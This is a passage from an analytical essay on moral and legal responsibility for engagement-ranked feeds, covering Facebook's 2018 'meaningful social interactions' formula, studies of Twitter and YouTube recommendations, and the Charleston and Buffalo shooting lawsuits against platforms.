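On this account, the origin of a desire does not settle whether it is a person's own. The student had her habit before she joined the platform, but it is not fully her own if she wishes on reflection that she would put the phone down. "She was like that already" can therefore be true without showing that the platform gives her what she wants. The man's anger may come largely from the feed, but it is his if he thinks about it and endorses it, so "the feed made him angry" can be true without excusing him. Brown mentions Charles Taylor's view that authentic desires must also relate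 to publicly shared values. That view might exclude hatred because of what the man wants, but it would not help decide whether the desire is his.

Clicks are poor evidence of endorsement too. Brown describes a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds. The software records the same twelve seconds whether he enjoyed the video, hated it, watched because it was eye-catching while thinking it a waste of time, or didn't watch it at all because his spouse was talking to him.

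Brown cites an experiment on habits like the student's, in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. 78% set binding limits without being paid to and kept them into the final weeks, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who join such a study may be unusually keen to cut down. Still, the result suggests that watching more than one would choose in advance is an ordinary weakness, so the objective test may suit the student's complaint better than the stranger's.

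Recommendations can also teach people something about themselves. Brown gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending shows and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. But users can also misread their recommendations. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim woman, Farah, who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims and concludes that she must behave like one, when the software is responding to her London neighbourhood. The aggrieved man could make a similar mistake if his feed fills with posts about immigrants because his former workmates click on them. He may decide that the posts reflect who he is, and a resentment he only half held may become part of his identity.

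Brown wants platforms to explain their recommendations and ask people what they want to see, though he acknowledges that many users ignore the controls they already have. The student's platform could ask her at noon whether she wants videos after midnight, and follow her answer. The platform would then give some weight to her considered wishes, not just to what she does when she is tired, without anyone else deciding when she should sleep.

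### Targets and aims

The postal inspectors chose Jacobson by name and wanted him to place an illegal order so they could prosecute him. Recommender designers typically write one formula for everybody, and they would prefer that the aggrieved man never attacked anyone. Haeg argues that entrapment is worse when the police mean to punish the person they entrap than when they are using him to reach a bigger criminal. A platform has no plan to punish the man, so saying that the feed entrapped him is misleading. He would also have no entrapment defence in court, because the company is not the police.

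The rule about evidence does not depend on anyone's aims. If the letters had changed Jacobson by accident, his later orders would have been equally poor evidence of his earlier character. Howard's duty does not require an aim either, although the dispute about intention in the arms dealer's case also applies to it.

The officer's aim can also count in his favour. Stanhope thinks entrapment is sometimes permissible, and even obligatory, because it can prevent serious harm to innocent people. Designers who rank for engagement cannot usually claim that the added risk of violence helps prevent something worse.

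Some commercial practices come closer to choosing a target. Brown recounts other scholars' discussion of a leaked Facebook strategy document, according to which the company could work out when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". It could have shown them advertisements at those moments. A company that did this would be picking people out for their vulnerability, as the inspectors picked out Jacobson for his tastes, but it would be trying to sell them something, not to see them come to harm.

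## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: how much the designers added

In January 2018, Facebook (now Meta) changed the formula behind its News Feed, the page of posts that users saw first when they opened the site. The stated aim was to get friends and families talking to each other. Within a year, some of the company's researchers were warning that the new formula rewarded outrage. When the warnings became public in 2021, a spokesman answered that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. The aggrieved man's designers could offer the same defence, but in Facebook's case a record exists of what the designers chose, what they learned and which remedies they turned down.

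Much of that record comes from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave internal documents to Congress in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the collection at more than 1,300 documents. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the company's integrity staff, who work on reducing harmful content, warns that many of these are off-the-cuff posts on an internal message board. The employees who wrote them often had no part in the decisions they discussed, and because the copies hide names and job titles, outsiders can't easily tell whose opinion mattered.

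### Two reasons for the change

Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, told users in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. It would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and would put posts from friends and family ahead of those from publishers and businesses. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. The designers therefore knew from the start that a comment is easy to provoke and may mean very little.

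In a post that Fortune (2018) quoted, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he was moving his product teams from "helping you find relevant content to helping you have more meaningful social interactions". He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for them than interacting with other people.

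The company had another, less publicised reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that draws on internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave. In a training video, an employee gave both reasons, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

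Facebook can want users to stay and also sincerely care about their well-being. But the two aims coincide only while the interactions it counts are good for the people having them.

### What a comment was worth

The staff called their new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and had little more than a month to build the first version. Metz reports for CNN, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, that they surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to predict how many new posts people would write in return. They used the results to settle on a scale for the first half of 2018.

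| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (including "angry"), or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. The company could then adjust the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

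Suppose a friend's holiday photograph gets 40 likes and two proper comments, for a total of 100 points. A post about immigrants and crime gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 15 comments in which people insult each other, for a total of 560. If strangers wrote everything under the second post, its score would fall to 168, which is still higher than the photograph's full score. A feed that sorts by predicted points will therefore tend to put the post about immigrants and crime first.

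This result did not require anyone at Facebook to favour anger. The formula had no term for the tone of a comment, so a five-word insult earned as much as a condolence of the same length. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the company's note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The survey found that many users put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with no added comment still earned five times as much as a like.

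Another part of the formula, which staff called "downstream MSI", raised a post in someone's feed if the software predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further along the chain of reshares. The aggrieved man may therefore see a post partly because the software predicted that his former workmates would argue about it, which weakens the defence that a feed only reflects the user's own clicks.

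### What the researchers found

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. According to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz cites, it increased likes and comments between users, the number of people using Facebook daily, and revenue. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the 2019 note records an increase in the time users spent looking at their feeds. According to one memo, the change also benefited users, who found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

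In the summer of 2018, months after the change, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official in writing that the new formula rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race.

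BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had an interest in reversing the change. A Facebook researcher then looked into his complaint and reported, in a November 2018 memo that Metz describes, that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the problem extended to 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and a shocking story may attract both clicks and angry comments on its own. It still suggested that publishers could profit from making people angry, and the researcher expected some of them to do so.

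Political parties gave the clearest reports of changed behaviour. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians who run nasty campaigns have a motive to blame an algorithm. Still, the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, which makes the accounts more credible.

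A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the new formula was no "sea change", because ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She added that the company had run three tests of the new scale on some users before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will always find some way to exploit an optimisation, which was why Facebook had an integrity team. Andy Stone, the spokesman who pointed to older partisan divisions, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. He was right, but the researchers had not claimed otherwise. In the first section's invented figures, nearly all the violence depended on a grievance that was older than the ranking, but ranking still added 200 attacks a year.

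### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Researchers proposed several changes to the formula, and the company adopted some of them.

| Proposed change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Show fewer "deep reshares", where the viewer is not a friend or follower of the original author | A data scientist proposed it in April 2019; Facebook used a similar limit in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia |
| Drop the downstream boost for political and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020 |
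| Drop the downstream boost for all posts | Zuckerberg declined in April 2020 to do this broadly if it reduced engagement |
| Count the angry reaction for less | Cut from 5 points to 1.5 after December 2019, then to zero around October 2020 |
| Give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | Facebook announced in August 2021 that it was gradually expanding tests |

Cutting the angry reaction's weight to zero probably had less effect than it might seem. In the example above, it lowers the quarrel's score from 560 points to 460, still far above the photograph's, because most of the points come from comments. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal by staff who had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable". They were evidently thinking about critics as well as users, though a company can do the right thing partly for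 the sake of its reputation.

The decision about the downstream boost matters more for responsibility. In early tests on political and health posts, reducing the boost had helped cut the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change. She wrote in a memo about their meeting that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Haugen later told the Senate, in testimony quoted by Good Morning America, that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI". She said this choice applied to Myanmar too, but Hagey and Horwitz report that changes were already under way there.

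An undated internal Facebook post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, helps explain why staff wanted the wider change. It announces a month-long test in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. Three groups, together 3% of users, would each get a different change: a limit on how fast posts could spread through resharing, fewer deep reshares, or no downstream boost on any post. Another 1% would serve as a comparison group. Staff wanted to remove the boost from all posts because the software for identifying political posts missed many of them in these countries. Facebook's narrower fix was therefore likely to be weakest where staff most feared violence.

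These fixes also avoid the objection that large platforms owe speakers neutrality, because a limit on deep reshares applies to every post regardless of its content. The team behind the test thought such changes were easier to defend because nobody has to judge individual posts. But a limit that slows rumours will also slow appeals for missing children, and a neutral rule can hurt one political side more than the other. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that Facebook held back some changes because of this worry, although the company denied withholding any because of its likely effect on one party.

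### What ranking added

The 2018 change replaced one ranked feed with another, so the designers' contribution that year was the difference between the two. Outsiders have only indirect evidence of that difference. According to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry*, the tracking company NewsWhip found that the change had pushed up articles on subjects such as abortion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages. But 2018 was also an American election year, and NewsWhip could not compare its results with a feed that had kept the old ranking. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that found that shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled compared with those of local Democratic parties. The researchers thought the formula might be responsible but said they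 could not know without seeing it.

Facebook was better placed to find out. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal document about surveying a 2018 ranking "holdout". The term usually means a group of users whom a company keeps on an older version for comparison, which lets it ask people on both versions the same questions.

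*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with showing the newest posts first. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

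The table gives the differences between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings usually vary. The out-group is the political side the reader opposes.

| Outcome | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
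| Hostility to the out-group in the tweet | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet picked at random from the ranked set would be angrier than one from the chronological set about 63% of the time. Readers also reported stronger emotions of every kind the researchers asked about, including happiness.

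Participants did not prefer the political tweets that ranking chose for them. Yet Milli and colleagues note that people in Twitter's own randomised experiments spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A Facebook employee also wrote in 2018 that use dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off. These findings conflict only if time spent shows what people value, and the student's late nights give reason to doubt that it does.

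The researchers assembled a third feed from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets the reader already agreed with. A designer who switched to it might calm the aggrieved man's feed but also remove his cousin's reply.

The experiment gives good evidence about exposure and how people felt right after reading. It gives much weaker evidence about attitudes, because everyone read both sets of tweets, so a lasting change could not be attributed to one set alone. It did not measure what people did afterward.

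A chronological feed today also differs from the feed people would have had if Facebook had never ranked posts. The Facebook employee argued in the 2018 presentation that ranking leaves almost no downside to adding a friend, because users with nothing in common will rarely see each other's posts. Someone who built up a long list of friends under ranking might find a chronological feed full of near-strangers. Turning ranking off for some users for a few weeks would show what the designers could achieve by turning it off for everyone now, but not everything that years of ranking had changed.

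Such comparisons also don't measure changes in what people write. A Polish voter who moved to a chronological feed would still read posts that a party had written for the ranked feed. Facebook's internal record contains better evidence about how these writers behaved than about any violence by readers.

### Small effects on very many people

A change in feeling of 0.17 standard deviations after reading a tweet may fade within hours. Suppose a much smaller effect lasts, and ranking leaves each of 100 million users 0.05 standard deviations more hostile to political opponents. Hardly anyone would notice this in themselves or in a friend. But if hostility follows a bell curve, the number of users more than three standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 135,000 to 159,000, or 18%.

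The same average shift could also come from a small group changing a lot. If 5 million users, picked at random, become more hostile by a full standard deviation and the other 95 million do not change, the average shift is still 0.05 standard deviations, but the extreme group grows by about 107,000 people instead of 24,000. An experiment would need roughly 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the average shift, and more to distinguish the two patterns. An experiment that large is expensive for a university but easy for a company that can assign 1% of several countries' users to a comparison group.

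Such a shift would give each user only a slight complaint, but Glover's bandits were responsible for the beans they took even though no villager could notice the loss of one. The designers can reply that tiny benefits count too, and that a slightly more entertaining evening for 100 million people is a large benefit. This is partly right, because we accept risks to strangers for convenience whenever we build a road. However, the harms should be compared with the benefits that a particular fix would remove. Without the downstream boost, users would still have had their friends, their ranked feed and most of their entertainment. The stranger whom the aggrieved man attacked also got nothing from the feed in return for the risk.

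Some objections to ranking concern a single interaction, such as the claim that the feed exploited the man's resentment by showing him a particular post. The usual replies are that the post was true, that he could have scrolled past it, and that it barely affected him. Structural objections concern the whole arrangement, including who has power over it and what it rewards. If Polish parties became more negative because the formula rewarded attacks, a citizen who had never opened Facebook still had to live with nastier politics, so telling her that nobody has to read the posts does not answer her complaint.

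The structural objection is also open to challenge, because the parties wrote the attacks and could have stopped. They are intervening agents in the sense discussed earlier, but they meet the legal conditions poorly because the company supplied part of their motive. A party that refused to attack would also have lost readers to one that did, and only the company could have changed what every party was competing for.

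### Many hands inside the company

"The company" refers to thousands of people. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible enough to blame. A person is usually to blame for a harm only if they knew or should have known about it and could have done something about it. In a large organisation, the person who knows about a harm may not be the one who can act on it.

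An engineer who helped set a comment at 30 points in December 2017 had some influence over the number but little idea of its effects, apart from the known problem of engagement bait. He also had a deadline of about a month. If he asked for a test of what people were commenting on and his managers refused, most of the responsibility for his ignorance is theirs. If it never occurred to him to ask, he was perhaps a little careless. He bears more responsibility if he was still in charge of the number after reading the November 2018 memo and didn't change it.

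The researcher who wrote that memo knew about the problem but could not change the formula. Warning the people who could was most of her duty, and an executive who has read a warning can no longer plead ignorance. Whether she had to do more depends on how serious the harm was, how her managers responded and what she would have risked. It would be unfair to expect every researcher to do what Haugen did. But a researcher who keeps improving the predictions behind a formula she believes is dangerous contributes to the danger, even if someone else would have taken her job.

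If Stepanov's memo is accurate, Zuckerberg had heard the case for dropping the downstream boost by April 2020. He also had the power to drop it, since according to Haugen he held over 55% of the voting shares. The problem of many hands is therefore much less serious for this decision than for the original weights. Haugen testified that at Facebook "The metrics make the decision", and that this is itself a decision, for which the chief executive is responsible (Rev, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*).

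In his defence, Zuckerberg had allowed the change for political and health posts and was willing to test a wider one. Some of the comments that a wider change would remove were presumably friendly. But he made approval depend on MSI, which the researchers said had stopped measuring anything meaningful. A fix that removes angry comments will always look bad on a scale that awards 30 points for each of them. He needed a different measure, such as asking users, to find out whether they would lose anything they cared about. According to the 2019 note, the ranking team had also concluded early that year that optimising for MSI no longer helped increase visits, which makes it harder to see why he protected it.

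Others share responsibility with him. Stepanov's superiors could have pressed the case again, and the engineers who ran the formula could have refused to extend it. They are less responsible than he is because they had less power and because each of them would probably have been overruled.

Some faults belong to the firm because they come from how it divides its work. Haugen told the senators that the teams responsible for growth were separate from those studying harm, and that new growth projects regularly undid hard-won safety changes. Each engineer might have been doing a reasonable job on the metric he was assigned. She also described understaffed teams that had an implicit reason not to build better detection systems, because they could not handle the cases they already knew about. A firm can end up knowing less than it should in this way even if nobody on the team is wilfully blind.

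Small shareholders pay part of any penalty and could not outvote Zuckerberg, so holding the firm responsible can look unfair to them, but they also shared in the profits. Holding the firm responsible also makes sense because Facebook still has the records of what the choice of 30 points did and can still change the formula, while the engineer who made that choice may have left years ago.

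## Extremist violence: recommending to people who already hold a grievance

In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, shot and killed nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. In May 2022 Payton Gendron, who was 18, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Relatives of the dead sued companies whose platforms the two men had used, so American judges have had to consider a real case like that of the stranger attacked by the aggrieved man. The families lost in both cases, but several of the judges' reasons have little to do with whether recommendations lead anyone to violence.

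### The Charleston suit

The plaintiff in the Charleston case, known in court papers as M.P., is the daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, whom Roof murdered. She hid under a desk in the church with her mother during the shooting, according to the ABA Journal. By her account, Roof's radicalisation began outside Facebook. In 2012 a Google search for "black on white crime" led him to a white nationalist group's website. She alleged that Facebook's software then recommended extremist groups to him and fed him posts that hardened his views, because divisive material keeps people engaged.

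Judge Keenan (2025), writing for two of the three judges on a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* on two grounds. The first was Section 230, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. M.P. said she was challenging a defective product, the algorithm. Keenan answered that M.P. could not show the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of post over another, and that publishers also arrange other people's material, as when a newspaper puts the story most likely to sell on its front page.

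The second ground was causation. M.P. had not said how much time Roof spent on Facebook or how he became radicalised there, and she offered no facts linking his use of it to the murders. Her claims would therefore have failed even without Section 230.

Judge Rushing dissented in part. She agreed that Section 230 protected the ranking of posts, but not the recommendation of groups, because Facebook itself wrote the words "Groups You Should Join". She also thought M.P. had probably alleged enough about causation to be allowed to look for evidence. She cited, among other allegations, the claim that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all decisions to join extremist groups on the platform. Keenan replied that M.P. had never claimed that Roof joined a particular group because Facebook recommended it. The case ended when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

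If the 64% figure is right, any given decision to join such a group probably followed a recommendation. But some of the people who clicked on a recommendation might have searched for the group anyway, much as Calvert would have found another bookmaker. Joining a group is also very different from committing murder. The figure is therefore more useful for judging the company than for explaining Roof. Managers who had seen it would have known that the feature was recommending extremist groups to people who then joined them, and they could have stopped those recommendations for all users without working out which ones were dangerous.

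### The Buffalo suits

Gendron believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that someone is deliberately replacing white populations with non-white immigrants. He planned his attack for months and drove more than 200 miles to carry it out. The survivors and families claimed that recommendation software on the platforms he used had fed him a steady stream of racist and violent material. They also claimed that the platforms were addictive by design, whatever they showed him, and that his addiction had isolated him and left him open to radicalisation.

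A trial judge let the suits go ahead in 2024, but a state appeals court dismissed the claims against the platforms in July 2025 by three votes to two. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, Justice Lindley (2025) wrote for the majority that Section 230 barred the claims. The families had relied on a federal ruling about a girl who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The judges in that case treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. Lindley replied that the First Amendment protects recommendations if they are a company's own speech, so the platforms would win either way.

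Lindley's free-speech argument is hard to reconcile with the defence that a feed merely reflects the user. In the ruling he relied on, the Supreme Court expressly did not consider feeds that respond only to what users do online, without any standards of the company's own. Lindley responded that the families had accused the companies of choosing material to keep Gendron engaged. A company that says "we only gave him what he clicked on" may therefore weaken its claim to be an editor. Saying that ranking expresses its own judgement would strengthen its free-speech claim but make it harder to excuse what it chose to show.

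Lindley also rejected the claim about addiction. He wrote that the families could not plausibly say Gendron would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. This is a good reason to think the racist material was a necessary part of what led to the attack, but it doesn't show that the addictive features were unnecessary. Someone who could put his phone down might have read the same posts for ten minutes a day and lost interest. In Mackie's terms, the features and the posts could both be necessary parts of one sufficient set of conditions, along with any dispositions Gendron already had.

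The families had a legal reason to separate the racist posts from the addiction. A claim about the posts faced a Section 230 defense, while a claim about addiction alone left out the racism needed to make sense of the attack. In a brief to the state's highest court, Gupta Wessler (2026) argued for the families that the platforms were addictive regardless of content. The most plausible account of how a feed might have contributed to the attack involves both the posts and the addiction, but it was the hardest to bring to court.

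Justice Nowak, dissenting from Lindley's opinion, began by quoting Gendron on being unable to put his phone down at two in the morning: "I'm a literal addict to my phone". Gendron resembled both imaginary users in the first section, the man with the grievance and the student who could not stop watching. Nowak thought the companies could have removed night-time notifications or helped users limit their time without reviewing any posts.

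New York's highest court upheld the dismissal in November 2026 by four votes to three. Goldman's *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026) explains that the claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan failed because the families had not specified which features of those services were addictive. The majority rejected the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit on causation, holding that Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain as a matter of law". It did not decide whether Section 230 protected these companies, according to WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026), although a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*, describes the ruling as keeping their immunity.

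The majority limited its ruling to cases in which addictive features allegedly harmed the attacker, not the people suing. John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, told reporters that by this logic Gendron could sue over his addiction but his victims' families could not. Dram-shop laws often do the opposite, making it easier for an injured pedestrian to sue the bar than for the drinker to do so. This difference is easier to defend on the basis of intent, since a drunk driver does not mean to hit anyone, than on the basis of who chose to take the risk. The people shopping in Buffalo had no part in Gendron's use of his phone.

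The federal ruling and Lindley's rested mainly on immunity, while the last New York ruling rested on causation for the largest platforms. All three courts decided only whether the complaints were good enough to proceed. They assumed the alleged facts were true, and nobody had to produce internal experiments or the attackers' viewing records. The rulings are therefore poor evidence of what the recommendations did.

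The Knight Institute proposed a compromise in a brief for the Buffalo appeal, described on its page *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Section 230 would protect recommendation algorithms unless they contributed materially to the alleged illegality in some way beyond "mere amplification". The institute feared that removing the protection altogether would devastate free speech online. That risk is a reason to limit lawsuits, since a company facing ruinous claims might remove anything controversial. But it does not morally excuse designers for amplifying material when they know that doing so is dangerous and could easily stop.

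### Too passive and too remote

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which it later relied on in the gun makers' case, did not depend on Section 230. An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance. They said that Islamic State had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies' software had recommended the group's videos to people likely to be interested.

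The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas regarded the recommendation software as part of the platforms' general infrastructure, because it matched content with users likely to want it, regardless of what the content was. Once the software was running, the companies had at most stood back and watched. The relatives were really complaining that the companies had not done enough to remove Islamic State, and the Court found no general duty to do so.

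The companies' link to the attack was also weak. The relatives did not allege that Islamic State had used the platforms to plan the shooting, or that the companies had given the group special help. If such a distant connection were enough, the companies would be liable for every attack Islamic State committed. The Court did not rule out liability for a supplier that provides an ordinary service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

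Indifference to content is a weaker defence than the Court suggested. Facebook's 2018 formula ignored the tone of comments but still gave a quarrel more points than a holiday photograph. A designer who learns that an indifferent rule consistently favours one kind of post can no longer claim to have no influence over which kind people see. The word "passive" also fits poorly, because the software selects new items every time someone opens an app.

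The argument about remoteness is stronger, but it applies less well to Buffalo. Gendron had used the platforms himself and written about it, so the families could at least describe a path from the feed to the killer. They also did not need to show that the companies had knowingly helped him, because they sued for negligence and defective design, which can cover a risk that a company should have noticed but did not.

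### Technological seduction

*Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization* (Alfano, Carter and Cheong, 2018) describes how design and choice might together lead people to radicalise themselves online. Others blame either the people or the technology. Seduction, in the paper's sense, works by suggestion. The seducer treats a person as if they already have a certain desire or belief, and the person gradually comes to accept it as their own.

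Top-down seduction comes from the way designers organise what a visitor sees. For example, a news site with a permanent section called "Immigrant crime", next to "Sport" and "Weather", presents immigrant crime as an ordinary subject that any sensible reader follows. Nobody has to argue for this view, and a visitor who clicks on the heading has already partly accepted it.

Bottom-up seduction comes from software that learns from users' behaviour, such as autocomplete and recommender systems. If the aggrieved man types "why do immigrants" and the search box suggests "commit crime", he learns that other people ask the same thing. He may also take the suggestion as a sign of what he wanted to know. This can happen without any designer intending it. His click then becomes part of the data that shapes the suggestions he sees next.

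The loop does not have to lead to extremism. Suppose one video raises the man's interest in a subject by one unit, and the resulting recommendations raise it by half a unit, then a quarter, and so on. The total increase approaches two units. In general, if each round adds a fraction *g* of the previous round's increase, the total approaches 1/(1 − *g*), which is 2 when *g* is 0.5 and 10 when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, his interest keeps growing until something else stops it, such as boredom or a new job. A loop with a low *g* still amplifies his interest, although the popular image of a "rabbit hole" assumes that *g* is high.

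The philosophers' account explains how a man can choose every step and still end up somewhere he would not have gone alone. It also shows why responsibility may be shared, since the loop depends on both his clicks and the designers' rule for responding to them. But it does not establish how often or how strongly this mechanism operates.

### What studies of YouTube found

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) combined surveys of 1,181 Americans with records of their web browsing in 2020. About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an "alternative" channel, which is less extreme than an extremist channel but can serve as a route to one, and 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel. But 0.6% of participants accounted for about 80% of the time spent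 on extremist channels.

The heaviest viewers tended to be people who had expressed strong resentment about race or gender in earlier surveys. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos, and rarely followed them when they did. These findings offer little support for the idea that YouTube was turning many ordinary viewers into extremists.

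Recommending extremist videos to people who already hold a grievance fits the idea of amplifying a disposition better than that of causing an outcome. Subscribing to a channel leads YouTube to recommend more of its videos, so a resentful viewer's first choice affects what appears on many later pages. How much the designers added depends on the baseline. On Howard's proposed baseline, where people find posts only by following or searching for the author, subscribers could have found most of these videos anyway. The designers added more if the baseline is a system that takes subscriptions into account for music and cookery channels but not for extremist ones.

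The earlier surveys give independent evidence of the disposition, which clicks alone cannot, but they do not show what caused it. Someone who was resentful before the researchers began tracking him had probably been using YouTube for years, and its older recommendations may have contributed to his resentment.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of a viewer's choices from the effect of YouTube's recommendations. They built bots that watched the same sequence of videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat them as that person. After a while, one bot kept copying the person while the others picked videos from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference in what the bots then watched shows whether the person watched more partisan material than the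 recommendations alone would have supplied.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people did. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos, who were evidently seeking them out. In another test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old preference after roughly 30 videos, though those on the homepage changed more slowly. Because the effect faded so quickly, the feedback loop seems unlikely to escalate unless users keep choosing partisan videos.

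The comparison leaves out two things that matter for responsibility. The real people were also using YouTube with its recommendations, so the study compares two ways of using a recommender and does not show what they would have watched without one. A bot also has no beliefs that a video could change. If six months of recommendations had made a man more partisan, the change would appear in his clicks as his own preference, and the bot that copied him would reproduce it. The study also covers partisan content, most of which is far from calls for violence.

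*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, by Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023), found less reassuring results using 100,000 automated accounts that followed trails of recommendations. For right-leaning accounts, the recommendations matched their politics more closely further along the trail. Channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but up to 40% of the most right-wing accounts encountered at least one. Real people don't follow recommendations as consistently as these accounts did. The two bot studies are compatible, because a recommender can show a partisan viewer more of what he likes and still show him less of it than he would find for himself.

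None of these studies shows how the videos affected people's opinions. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Across four experiments, they showed nearly 9,000 participants real YouTube videos on a site built to look like YouTube, with either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant had only limited effects on participants' policy views. The researchers concluded that the burden of proof is now on people who say algorithms polarise users.

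That seems fair for the claim that slanted recommendations quickly change most people's politics, but it is too broad for the claim about violence. The experiments were short, and an average opinion about policy is weak evidence about the few people who already hold a strong grievance. Even studies of those people would usually be too small. At the first section's invented risks of 1 and 3 violent acts a year per 10,000 aggrieved users, an experiment would have to follow nearly 80,000 such users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If all 1,181 participants in the Chen study had been aggrieved users on the ranked feed, the expected number of violent acts in a year would have been about 0.35.

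In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Chen and colleagues collected their data after that, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the period since the 2019 changes. Their findings therefore aren't evidence that the system was harmless when Roof was becoming radicalised, and alarming findings about that older system may not apply to YouTube in 2022. Results about the sidebar also may not apply to Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, where the software chooses each next video and the viewer only swipes.

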